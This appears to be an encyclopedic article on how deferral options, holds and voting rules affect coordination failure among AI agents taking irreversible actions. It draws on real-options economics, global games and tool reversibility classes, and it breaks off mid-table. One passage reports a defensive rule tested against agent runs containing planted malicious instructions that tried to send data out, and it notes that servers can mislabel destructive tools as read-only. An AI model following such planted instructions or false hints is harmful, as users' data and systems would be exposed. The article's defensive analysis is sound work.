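# Deferral options and coordination failure among AI agents taking irreversible actions

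## Irreversible actions, coordination failure and the value of waiting

Coordination failure among AI agents occurs when the actions of several agents combine into a result worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. It does the most damage when the actions are irreversible, because no later correction can repair the result. One possible remedy is a deferral option, which lets an agent act now or wait and decide later. Economists have studied the value of such an option for a single decision-maker since the 1970s, and since the 1990s they have used global games to analyse groups whose members succeed or fail together. Engineers of databases and distributed systems have built mechanisms that keep an operation from taking effect too early. Evidence on how agents based on language models behave dates mostly from 2025 and 2026.

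### Agents, tool calls and actions that nobody can undo

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples. The AI model at the centre of an agent produces only output, such as text, by itself and needs tools to affect anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools. The model uses a tool by producing a tool call, which is output that names the tool and the details of a request, such as "transfer this sum to that account". The surrounding software reads the request and carries it out.

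In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort AI agents' actions into four classes. Some actions, like reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Others can be undone exactly, as when an agent deletes a file it created. A third class can't be undone but can be compensated for, as when an agent sends a correction after a mistaken email, or cancels a ticket and pays the fee. The fourth class is irreversible, because no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. Their examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup. Once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what its user turns out to want, no planner can fully satisfy the user. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only changing the tools or the workflow helps, such as by deferring the irreversible steps.

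The boundary of the last class is not entirely firm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs one way. A usable definition therefore has to consider what undoing an action would take. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take more resources than anyone would spend.

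*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring the exact state that existed before a tool call. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the party responsible must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A deleted public message fails the third requirement because its readers still know what it said.

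Other agents can also turn a reversible action into an irreversible one. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on files that a second writer had changed after the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original bytes but destroyed the second writer's work. Similarly, dropping a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but deleted a row that someone had since added. An agent working alone could have undone either action safely.

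### Four forms of coordination failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. Deferral is relevant to both, but miscoordination is the simpler case because no agent has a motive to do harm. When actions are irreversible, four forms of miscoordination need separate names.

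- A *shortfall* occurs when too few agents join an action that would have paid if enough had joined. Five agents could move a company's services to a new system, which works only if at least four of them move; two move and cannot go back, while three stay where they are.
- A *collision* occurs when agents take actions that are each sensible alone and harmful together. Two agents each delete a duplicate of the same archive to save space, each relying on the copy that the other is deleting.
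- An *ordering failure* occurs when an agent acts before a step it depends on is complete. One agent erases the old customer records while another is still copying them.
- A *lone action* is one agent's irreversible act, taken on its own mistaken judgement, that binds all the others. Nine agents recognise a document as a confidential draft, and the tenth takes it for the final version and publishes it.

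We have no reason to expect waiting to affect all four in the same way. A ten-minute delay may give the records time to finish copying, but in the shortfall case the same delay may be why too few agents acted.

### Why a single decision-maker gains by waiting

The classic argument, from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), is that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs justifies some restriction of the activity in certain important cases. Suppose an owner can clear a forest now or next year. Clearing is irreversible, while preserving the forest this year leaves both options open next year. Keeping them open has value if the owner will learn in the meantime how valuable the forest is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. If the forest proves valuable, preserving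 it after the wait yields 320 and clearing it yields 140; if it proves ordinary, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it yields 140. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case, while one who must decide today has to make the same choice for both.

Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion in 1974. A rational decision-maker who expects more information before later choices will take a less irreversible position today, which economists call the irreversibility effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested it on human subjects making choices framed as portfolio and investment decisions, and report strong support. The effect is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices and does not always hold when people choose how much to commit. Most tool calls are all-or-nothing, so this limitation matters little here.

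A parallel literature on "real options" treats a business investment like a financial option. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) considers a firm that can build a factory at a cost it will never recover, before or after it learns whether the price of the product has risen or fallen. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the basic versions of the land problem and the factory problem are formally equivalent. Both rest on one inequality:

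E[max(act, refrain)] ≥ max(E[act], E[refrain])

The left side is the average result when the decision-maker learns the facts before picking the better course. The right side is the average result of picking the course with the better average without learning the facts first. The left side is never smaller than the right side, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

The simplest case for an agent runs as follows. An agent can place an order that it cannot cancel. With probability p the order is sound and brings a gain G; otherwise it brings a loss L. Acting now is worth

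pG − (1 − p)L.

Suppose instead that the agent waits and learns the truth. It then places the order only if the order is sound, and by that time only a share δ of the gain is left. Waiting is worth

δpG.

With p = 0.8, G = 10, L = 20 and δ = 0.9, acting now is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Let k be the fraction of the payoff lost by acting late, here 1 − δ = 0.1. Waiting is better when the expected loss it avoids, (1 − p)L, exceeds the expected gain it forfeits, kpG. In this example, the avoided loss is 4 and the forfeited gain is 0.8. Acting now would do equally well only if delay halved the gain, or if the agent were about 95 per cent sure of the order from the start.

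All of this advantage comes from learning. If the agent waits and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble with a smaller prize, worth 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, which is less than the 4 from acting at once. Fisher makes the general point that the option to postpone has value only because decision-makers learn by waiting and are still free to use what they learn. If the agent waits, the information adds 4 (7.2 against 3.2). Having the option to wait adds 3.2 (7.2 against 4), which is 0.8 less because delay lowers the expected value of the gamble.

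Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, neither the spending on controls nor the warming that builds up while governments wait can be undone. An agent that postpones closing a security hole faces the same trade-off. The formula above sets the worst outcome of waiting at zero, so any damage that accumulates in the meantime has to be subtracted.

### What changes when there are several agents

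Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives over time whatever the decision-maker does, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, studies the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. Groups of agents often fall between these two cases, because an agent can learn without committing itself, provided that someone else commits.

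Suppose two agents, A and B, each face the order described above with the same new supplier, and each can learn whether the supplier is sound only by watching the outcome of the other's order. If B orders now, waiting is worth 7.2 to A. If B also waits, A learns nothing and must gamble later, which is worth 3.2, less than the 4 it could have had by ordering immediately. So A should wait only if it thinks the chance that B will order now is above one in five. B faces the same choice. If each expects the other to go first, both wait, and their combined result is 6.4, compared with 8 if both order at once and 11.2 if one orders and the other waits. A single decision-maker should wait given these numbers, but if both agents follow that rule, they get the worst of the three outcomes.

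In a shortfall, unlike in the order example, an action's chance of success depends on what the other agents do. When a move to a new system needs four agents out of five, each agent that waits lowers the chance of success for those that go ahead, and an agent that expects others to wait has a reason to wait too. The p in the formula then depends partly on what the agents believe about one another, so an agent can no longer look it up as a fact about the world.

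Another agent can also take away the option to wait. Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, considers firms that could each invest in the same market. In a patent race the first to succeed takes everything, so a firm that waits to learn more may lose the chance to invest. In the extreme case, waiting has no value and the firm simply compares expected values. When the first investment reveals the state of demand to other firms, each firm would prefer its rival to go first. Weeds's broader point is that rivalry can determine whether the option exists at all, as well as reduce its value. Firms in a race may still both prefer to wait if moving early would prompt the rival to speed up and eliminate the lead. Developers of AI models face a version of this problem when they decide on a launch, which means making a model available outside the company.

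### Chosen waiting, imposed holds and latency

Three different things can make an action take effect later than it might have, and it is easy to take one for another.

A deferral option lets the agent itself choose to wait and decide again later. Each agent has a private signal, which is imperfect information about whether the action will succeed, and its choice can reveal something about that signal. An agent that waits probably has a discouraging signal, and others who notice the wait can infer this.

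A hold temporarily keeps a requested action from taking effect, whether or not the agent chose to wait. For example, the approval gate that Waghmare and Sufi describe sorts each tool call into one of five classes of reversibility and asks for approval before any call in the three classes hardest to undo. The agent has already made its request, so other agents cannot infer anything about its confidence from the pause. Every hold needs a release rule, which sets when the hold ends and whether the action then goes ahead or is cancelled. The commit is the moment when the action takes effect and nobody can withdraw it any longer.

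Latency is delay in communication. If a message takes three seconds to cross the network, its effect comes three seconds later, but the agent decided before sending it and nobody reconsiders while it is in transit. Latency also delays news of what other agents have done, so an agent acts on outdated information.

In the worked example, the three types are worth different amounts. A chosen wait that ends in knowledge is worth 7.2. A hold is worth as much only if someone learns the truth before the commit and can still cancel. A hold that always ends in approval is worth 3.2, the same as latency of equal length, because the order still goes through, late and with the same risk. Some systems mix the types. LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, has a function that lets an agent pause to request human approval, as Zhai and colleagues note. The agent chooses when to pause, and a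 person decides how the pause ends.

An agent that hears nothing from another agent cannot tell whether that agent is waiting, is under a hold, or has just acted but the news has not arrived. These cases call for different responses, so a system that relies on agents watching one another has to make the cases distinguishable.

### What a global game is

Because each agent's best choice depends on its guess about the others, a theory of waiting in groups must explain how agents form those guesses. The usual tool is the global game. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced it in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* as a game whose payoffs come from a random draw that each player observes with some error.

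Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe two players who each decide whether to invest. A number θ represents the underlying conditions. If both invest, each receives θ; a player who invests alone receives θ − 1; a player who stays out receives nothing. If θ is above 1, investing is the better choice whatever the other player does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is. Between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. At θ = 0.7, two investors gain 0.7 each but a lone investor loses 0.3, so a player should invest only if they expect the other to invest. Either expectation is self-fulfilling if both players hold it. If both players know θ exactly, the theory does not predict which of the two outcomes, or equilibria, will occur.

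This changes if each player's signal contains a small private error. A player with a very good signal invests whatever the other player does. A player with a slightly less good signal knows that the other may well have a very good one, so investing is worthwhile for them too, and the same reasoning extends to successively lower signals. A matching argument for not investing starts from very bad signals and works upwards. In games where each player gains more from acting as more of the others act, the two arguments usually meet at a single cutoff. Players invest only if their signal is above it, so there is one equilibrium.

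In a range of conditions just below the cutoff, neither player invests, though both would profit if both did. This shortfall arises even when both players reason correctly. In versions with many players, the success threshold is the weakest underlying conditions under which joint action still succeeds, so a lower threshold means fewer shortfalls. A deferral option adds a second date to the game. A player can act early on its private signal alone, or late, at cost k, after receiving a feedback signal, which is what it learns from the early players' actions. Whether this lowers the threshold depends on how much the late players learn and on how many players still act early enough for others to learn from them.

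## Deciding which actions to hold

Holding every tool call would slow agents down and, for most calls, protect nothing. An operator can first sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. For each irreversible action, the operator can then identify which coordination failure it risks and what the agent would have to learn during a wait to avoid that failure. If no useful information can arrive in the time available, a hold only delays the action.

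### Reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, numbered R0 to R4, one more than Zhai and colleagues. The additional class, R3, covers actions that need a person, an outside process or an unbounded amount of work to recover from, as well as changes to credentials and access rights. The table below shows roughly how the two schemes correspond. Its examples come from Waghmare and Sufi's tests on Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, and SQLite, a database.

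| Four classes | Five classes | Tool call | Result of trying to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | R0, no effect | View the changes marked for the next Git snapshot | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible | R1, restorable | Save a snapshot in Git | A reset restores the earlier state, unless a merge was in progress |
| Compensable | R2, compensable | Create a database table | Dropping the table can leave an empty internal table behind |
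| No counterpart | R3, hard to recover | Clear the list of marked changes | Marking a file again can pick up a newer version than before |
| Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Run an update on a database | The update is final before the call returns, so a rollback has nothing to cancel |

A tool's name is not enough to determine its class. In the tests on database updates, the researchers could restore the old value if they had saved it beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let an operator lower an action's class by saving the prior state, if the system confirms the copy before the call runs. A copy of a private file justifies a lower class only for changes to that file, never for payments, access changes or disclosure. Where a copy is enough, it can replace a hold and takes the agents less time.

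The class also depends on the environment and on the details of the request. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A database request that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme gives each tool the class of its broadest effect, lowers that class only for narrowly defined requests, and treats any unrecognised tool as R4.

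Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools. They labelled 62 per cent as having no effect and 21.5 per cent as irreversible, so the first pass removes most tools from consideration. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. Only one of the 31 tools labelled restorable kept that rating. A co-author's AI-assisted review can't establish which labels are right, but the disagreement is a good reason to test an undo procedure before relying on it.

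Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a whole task as the share of available tools that either change nothing or have exact inverses. A task with twelve tools, nine of them in these classes, has a ratio ρ of 0.75. They infer that an agent taking n steps should expect at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with a single irreversible tool may call it at every step, so an operator can use the ratio to compare sets of tools but not to decide which calls to hold.

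### Disclosure, payments and messages

Disclosure fails the requirement that no outsider has seen the changed state, so Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

A payment usually fails a different requirement, that the party responsible can restore the earlier state without anyone else's help. Once the money has settled, the payer needs the recipient or a bank to return it. Even a full refund may not undo every consequence, for example if the payer missed another bill in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not accept a refund function as proof that a payment is compensable.

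The two schemes differ on how to treat messages. Zhai and colleagues accept a correction as compensation for a mistaken email because they ask whether the final result is acceptable to the user. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether the sender can take back what the recipient learned. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter test suits groups of agents better when a recipient can act before the correction arrives. If one agent mistakenly reports that it has finished copying the customer records, another may erase the originals within seconds.

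Applying the stricter test everywhere would hold much ordinary communication. Waghmare and Sufi limit the test. If a change merely triggers an automatic notification, they classify it by whether the change itself is recoverable. They acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. If other agents act on notifications automatically, an operator should treat the notification as part of the action.

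### What tool hints declare

An operator with hundreds of tools will want to take the classes from information that already comes with them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is part of the specification of a standard, MCP, through which programs called servers offer tools to language models. The application that connects the model to a server is the client. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes in a blog post:

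- *Read-only* means that the tool does not modify its environment. The default is no.
- *Destructive* means that the tool's changes may destroy something and not merely add to it. The default is yes.
- *Idempotent* means that repeating the call with the same details is safe. The default is no.
- *Open-world* means that the tool deals with external entities. The default is yes.

A client that follows the defaults makes the most cautious assumptions about a tool with no hints. Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, but under MCP a tool that deletes a file can be idempotent, because deleting the file twice does no more damage than deleting it once.

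Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes. Read-only tools became R0 and all other open-world tools R4. Among the remaining tools, non-destructive ones became R1 and destructive ones R3. No combination of hints yields R2, so a booking that the customer can cancel for a fee looks the same as one that is final. Of 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 had a different class from their draft label. For 61 of them, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. Of these, 41 would have needed approval only under the hints and 20 only under the labels, including ten that were read-only by their hints but labeled irreversible. Because the labels are drafts, these figures measure disagreement, not the error rate of the hints.

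A hint is also only as reliable as the server that supplies it, since a server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of programming documentation, the Model Context Protocol's developers go further and tell clients never to base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's hints. During the original design discussion, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust.

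An operator who believes a false warning that a tool is destructive adds an unnecessary hold, but one who believes a false assurance that it is read-only lets an irreversible action through unchecked. Hints from unknown servers can therefore justify adding a hold but not removing one. According to the blog post, most clients don't yet make such distinctions and treat the user's decision to install a server as sufficient evidence of trust. The post recommends relying on enforceable controls, such as network restrictions, for firm guarantees.

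Even an honest hint describes one tool in isolation, while the danger may come from a combination. A tool that searches email is harmless until the agent can also send what it finds to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that accounts for such combinations. After an agent has read data, the rule treats any call that could carry data out as R4 unless the operator has approved the destination. They applied it to records of earlier agent runs, some containing planted malicious instructions. The rule would have stopped all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that stopped anything that writes. It would have caught the extra eleven only because it treated web requests as a way for data to leave. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, against 1,895 for the simpler rule. The runs involved attacks on agents rather than coordination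 failures, so they are weak evidence of how often a hold would prevent a collision, but they do give an idea of the burden, about 1.6 interruptions per harmless run.

### What a wait has to reveal

The first pass gives the operator a list of irreversible actions, some of which do not involve other agents. For example, if one agent alone handles a company's electricity bill, whether to delay payment is a problem for a single decision-maker. For actions that do involve other agents, which information is useful depends on the failure that the action risks.

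| Failure | What the agent must learn | Possible source | When waiting fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | How many others will join | Binding promises, or a count of agents that have already acted | Every agent waits for the count to rise |
| Collision | What others are about to do | Announced plans, or a shared record of claims | Others change their plans after the check |
| Ordering failure | Whether the earlier step is done | Confirmation from the system performing the step | The earlier step is itself waiting for this action |
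| Lone action | What others judge | Judgements that the others formed separately | The others make the same mistake |

An agent does not get any of this information just by waiting for a fixed time. Suppose that copying the customer records takes less than ten minutes on 90 per cent of occasions. An agent that always waits ten minutes and then erases the originals will destroy uncopied records one time in ten. An agent that checks for confirmation avoids the loss and usually acts sooner. In a shortfall, the agent needs to know how many others will act. If a move to a new system needs four agents out of five, each agent has to learn that at least three others will move.

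An agent's check for conflicting actions can go out of date before the agent acts. Agent A may check that B has no plan to delete its copy of an archive, then B checks A's plans, and both delete their copies. Preventing this requires a mechanism, such as a lock, that makes one agent's claim binding on the other. If two agents are each waiting for the other to finish a step, they are in a deadlock, and waiting longer will not resolve it.

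One tool call can carry several of these risks. Suppose an agent is about to delete a table of old customer records that has no backup. Another agent may still be copying the table, a third may be about to delete the only other copy, and the first agent may be wrong that the company no longer needs the data. A hold that ends when the copying ends deals only with the ordering failure, so the operator has to list every failure the action risks before deciding what the hold should wait for.

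### How the four forms fit into miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues count agents as sharing a goal only if they have identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. The researchers describe three ways miscoordination arises: incompatible strategies, credit assignment and limited interactions.

Incompatible strategies are the closest match for collisions. In a driving experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American conventions, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Either convention works when everyone follows it. Waiting would help such drivers only if they used the time to find out each other's convention.

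Limited interactions are situations in which agents have little shared history and either lack the time to communicate or would need too many resources to do so. Delay is useful here because it can give agents time to send a message before they act. This applies to all four forms. Credit assignment is the difficulty of telling which agent's action produced a result. It concerns how agents learn from experience, so it corresponds to none of the four forms, but it limits what a waiting agent can learn by watching others. If three agents act and the result is bad, an observer may not know which action to avoid.

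Ordering failures and lone actions are not among the three, but they still fit the definition, since agents with the same goal achieve less than they could have. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have identical preferences and can communicate, one can simply announce its intended action and the others can follow, because nobody has a reason to lie. This would prevent many shortfalls and collisions, but it works less well against lone actions, because the agent making the announcement may be the one that is mistaken.

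### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse in detail actions that one agent can take alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits imported into Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits, and only one of them had to misjudge the consequences for it to happen.

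In their model, N agents each consider the same initiative, and all want to proceed only if it benefits everyone. Each estimates its value with an independent random error. If the initiative is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability p of judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten agents can each publish a confidential draft, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for the final version. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so there is a 40 per cent chance that someone publishes it. With twenty agents, the chance of publication rises to 64 per cent. This happens even though no agent is selfish or biased towards publishing. The group's average judgement is very reliable, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic agent, whose judgement is likely to be further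 from the truth in a larger group.

If all ten agents pause for an hour and then decide on the same information, the chance of publication is still 40 per cent. Watching the others does not help either, because an agent cannot tell whether the other nine have decided against publishing or are also waiting, so the agents have to state their judgements.

### Pooling judgements

A few stated judgements are very informative when agents' errors are independent. Suppose that drafts and final versions are equally common and that each agent misidentifies either kind 5 per cent of the time. An agent that judges a document to be the final version is 95 per cent likely to be right. If one other agent disagrees, the probability falls to 50 per cent, and if a second also disagrees, it falls to 5 per cent.

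The group can also change the rule for acting. If at least two of the ten agents must agree to publish, the chance of publishing a draft falls from 40 to 8.6 per cent. If a majority must agree, the chance is about three in a million. Bostrom and colleagues note that even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting the tallest member decide. With a single decision-maker, the chance is 5 per cent, whatever the size of the group.

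Requiring all ten agents to agree is too strict. The final version of the document would have only a 60 per cent chance of being published, because any one agent could block it by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues treat such blocking as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one agent can wrongly prevent an action instead of wrongly taking it. Blocking is also an extreme case of a shortfall, because the action succeeds only if every agent joins. If nine of the ten agents were enough, the chance of failure would fall from 40 to 8.6 per cent.

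Agents that cannot communicate can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Each should judge the initiative's probable value by assuming that its own estimate is the highest in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for acting when true values average zero and both these values and the agents' errors have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is zero for a lone agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The calculation requires each agent to know roughly how many others could act. An AI agent often won't know this, but the operator who granted the permissions can count the agents that have them.

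Pooling also has drawbacks. When the action is a disclosure, consulting other agents may reveal the information that needs protection. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the historical objection that much progress came from people who defied the majority, and that a rule of conformity might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. This implies that an operator should check whether its AI agents are already too hesitant before adding a rule that makes them more so.

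### Copies of one model

All of these gains depend on the agents being independent, which is doubtful when all ten are copies of one model. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers can easily duplicate AI systems and list homogeneity and correlated failures among the risks of networks of agents. Bostrom and colleagues expect voting to reduce a shared bias only if the individual biases are at least partly independent.

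To extend the example, suppose that in a fraction c of cases all ten copies reach the same judgement, right or wrong, and that in the remaining cases they judge independently. The correlation between any two copies' errors is then c. The table gives the chance that the group publishes a confidential draft.

| Rule for publishing | Independent errors (c = 0) | Partly shared errors (c = 0.5) | Identical errors (c = 1) |
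|---|---|---|---|
| Any one agent may publish | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| At least two must agree | 8.6% | 6.8% | 5% |
| At least six must agree | 0.0003% | 2.5% | 5% |
| One named agent decides | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Correlation weakens the curse, because ten copies that always agree are no more likely to err than one, but it weakens majority voting much more. Compared with independent errors, c = 0.5 reduces the chance that at least one agent publishes by less than half, but makes a majority vote about nine thousand times as likely to fail. Even at c = 0.1, a majority publishes the draft in about 0.5 per cent of cases.

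The right value of c depends on where the errors come from. Copies share the same training, so a misleading title on the draft could fool all ten. Random variation in their output, or access to different documents, makes their errors more independent. When c is high, waiting for more copies to judge the action adds little. An operator would do better to hold the action until a person or a differently trained model has judged it, or until the agent has checked the document's status with whoever wrote it.

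## When the option to wait helps agents act together

An option to wait can reduce the risk that too few agents join, because agents that are unsure at first can join after seeing others do so. Dasgupta (2001), in *Coordination, Learning, and Delay*, worked out when this happens by adding a second date to a global game. His model has investors choosing between a safe project and a risky one, but it also fits agents that run separate services and must decide whether to adopt a new message format.

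### Dasgupta's model

Suppose a very large number of agents each run one service. An agent can switch its service to the new format at an early date, at a late date or never, and it cannot switch back. The format works if the share of services that switch, counting both dates, is at least 1 − θ, and fails otherwise. The number θ stands for conditions such as how well existing software translates between the two formats. At θ = 0.3, for example, 70 per cent of services have to switch. If θ is below 0, the format fails even if every service switches.

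An agent's payoff depends on when it switches and on whether the format works in the end.

| Agent's choice | Format works | Format fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switch early | 1 − c | −c |
| Switch late | 1 − k − c | −c |
| Never switch | 0 | 0 |

The benefit of a working format from the early date is 1, the cost of switching is c, and the cost of delay is k. Dasgupta assumes that k is less than 1 − c, so a late success is still worth having. The examples below use c = 0.3.

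No agent knows θ at the start. Each has a private signal, equal to θ plus a random error of its own with standard deviation σ. An agent that waits also receives a feedback signal, the share of services that switched early, which it sees with a small error.

The waiting agent can infer θ from this share. Suppose σ is 0.1 and every agent switches early if its private signal is above 0.3. If half of them switched early, θ must be about 0.3, since half of all signals lie above the true value. If 84 per cent switched, θ must be about 0.4, one standard deviation higher. The journal version, *Coordination and delay in global games* (Dasgupta, 2007), describes the late agents' advantage more generally as access to accurate private information.

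### The threshold when all agents move at once

If agents can switch only at the early date, each should switch when it thinks the probability of success is at least c (here 30 per cent). All agents use the same signal cutoff, and an agent whose signal is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent about switching, so it must think the probability of success is c.

When errors are very small, this agent knows θ almost exactly but has no idea how its own signal ranks among the others. It therefore regards every possible share of agents above the cutoff as equally likely. The format works if that share is at least 1 − θ, which has probability θ. The agent is indifferent when θ equals c, so the success threshold is

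θ* = c.

With c = 0.3, the services adopt any format that needs up to 70 per cent of them to switch. If a format needs 80 per cent, nearly all of them keep the old one, although each would gain 0.7 if they all switched.

### The threshold when agents choose their date

Switching at the late date costs c and brings 1 − k if the format works, so a waiting agent switches if it puts the probability of success at c/(1 − k) or higher. The feedback is so accurate that waiting agents almost always know whether the format will work, and they are unsure only when θ is almost exactly at the threshold. In that case, by the same argument about ranks, a share c/(1 − k) of them are not confident enough to switch.

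At the early date, an agent that puts the probability of success at P has an expected payoff of P − c from switching immediately. If it waits, it will switch only if the format will work, so its expected payoff is P(1 − k − c). The two payoffs are equal when P = c/(c + k), and agents with a lower P wait. When θ is at the threshold, those who wait make up a share c/(c + k) of all agents.

The services that never switch are those whose agents wait and then stay out, so their share is the product of the two. The format works if this share is no more than θ, which gives the threshold

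θ* = c/(c + k) × c/(1 − k) = c²/((c + k)(1 − k)).

The next table shows the result for c = 0.3, with the shares that switch when θ is exactly at the threshold.

| Cost of delay k | Confidence needed early | Confidence needed late | Switch early | Switch late | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to wait | 30% | – | 70% | – | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 33% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 46% | 46% | 54% | 25% | 0.213 |
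| 0.6 | 33% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 0.25 |

With k = 0.35, the services can adopt formats that need up to 79 per cent of them to join, compared with 70 per cent when nobody can wait. At both dates, services that can wait require more than the 30 per cent confidence they would otherwise need before joining. More of them still join in total because each has two chances to become convinced.

### Why a middling cost of delay works best

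A larger penalty for delay, k, makes agents more willing to switch early and less willing to switch late. If k is close to 0, almost everyone waits, and the agents play the one-date game at the late date. If k is close to 0.7, nobody who waits switches later, and the agents play the one-date game at the early date. The threshold is about 0.3 in both cases.

Between these extremes, the two quantities in the formula's denominator, c + k and 1 − k, always add up to 1 + c, so their product is largest when they are equal. The threshold is therefore lowest at k = (1 − c)/2, which is 0.35 here.

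Dasgupta's explanation is that the same increase in k, the cost of waiting, matters more to early decisions when k is small. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the cost. The share that switches early rises by 15 percentage points, and the share that switches late falls by 12.5. When k goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the early share rises by only about 4 points and the late share falls by nearly 7.

In this model, free waiting leaves the threshold where it would be without the option to wait. The possible gain also depends on the cost of switching. At the best k, the threshold falls by two thirds when c is 0.1 (from 0.1 to 0.033), but by only a seventh when c is 0.45 (from 0.45 to 0.385).

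Even at the best k, the agents miss some formats that would benefit all of them. Dasgupta shows that a planner who knew nothing about θ, but could tell agents what cutoffs to use, could make the threshold at least as low. The planner would have each agent choose its cutoffs as if everyone else would join. When errors are small, this also raises the agents' average payoff. An operator who writes the instructions for all the services is in much the same position.

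### Chosen order and assigned order

Operators often introduce a change in waves, with some services assigned to go first. Dasgupta analyses this case too. A share λ of the agents must decide at the early date, and the rest decide at the late date after seeing how many of the first group switched. An agent in the first wave that declines gets no second chance. The threshold is then

θ* = λc + (1 − λ)c/(1 − k).

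With λ = 0.5 and k = 0.35, the threshold is 0.381, which is worse than the 0.3 that results when all agents decide at once. The services can now adopt only formats that need no more than 62 per cent of them to take part. No division into waves brings the threshold below c, because the formula averages the thresholds for two one-date games, and the late game has the higher threshold. The second wave still benefits from what it sees, because its members choose correctly more often than they would if everyone had to decide late without feedback.

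At the threshold, when the operator assigns agents to waves, 70 per cent of the first wave and 54 per cent of the second join, an average of 62 per cent. When agents choose their own date, 54 per cent switch early and 54 per cent of the rest switch late, for a total of 79 per cent. The total is higher because doubters can wait and switch after the confident agents, whereas any wave picked in advance will include some doubters, who cannot join later if they decline.

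Dasgupta applies this to a government that wants foreign investors to finance a project. He suggests that it offer its bonds in two stages, let investors choose when to buy, and publish the take-up from the first stage. Similarly, an operator who needs waves for technical reasons could let services that declined the first wave join the second.

### Three effects on the agents' payoffs

A lower threshold is good for agents that want the format to work, but the threshold is only part of what determines their average payoff. Dasgupta distinguishes three effects of the option to wait:

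- The *coordination effect* is the change in the threshold. It is strongest at a middling k.
- The *learning effect* is the gain from better decisions by agents that wait. Its size for each waiting agent does not depend on k.
- The *direct payoff effect* is the loss of k by agents that join late. It grows with k.

The errors in the private signals determine which effect dominates. The table gives thresholds and average payoffs that follow from Dasgupta's equations when c = 0.3, feedback is accurate and θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

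| Option to wait | Threshold, tiny errors | Average payoff, tiny errors | Threshold, σ = 1 | Average payoff, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
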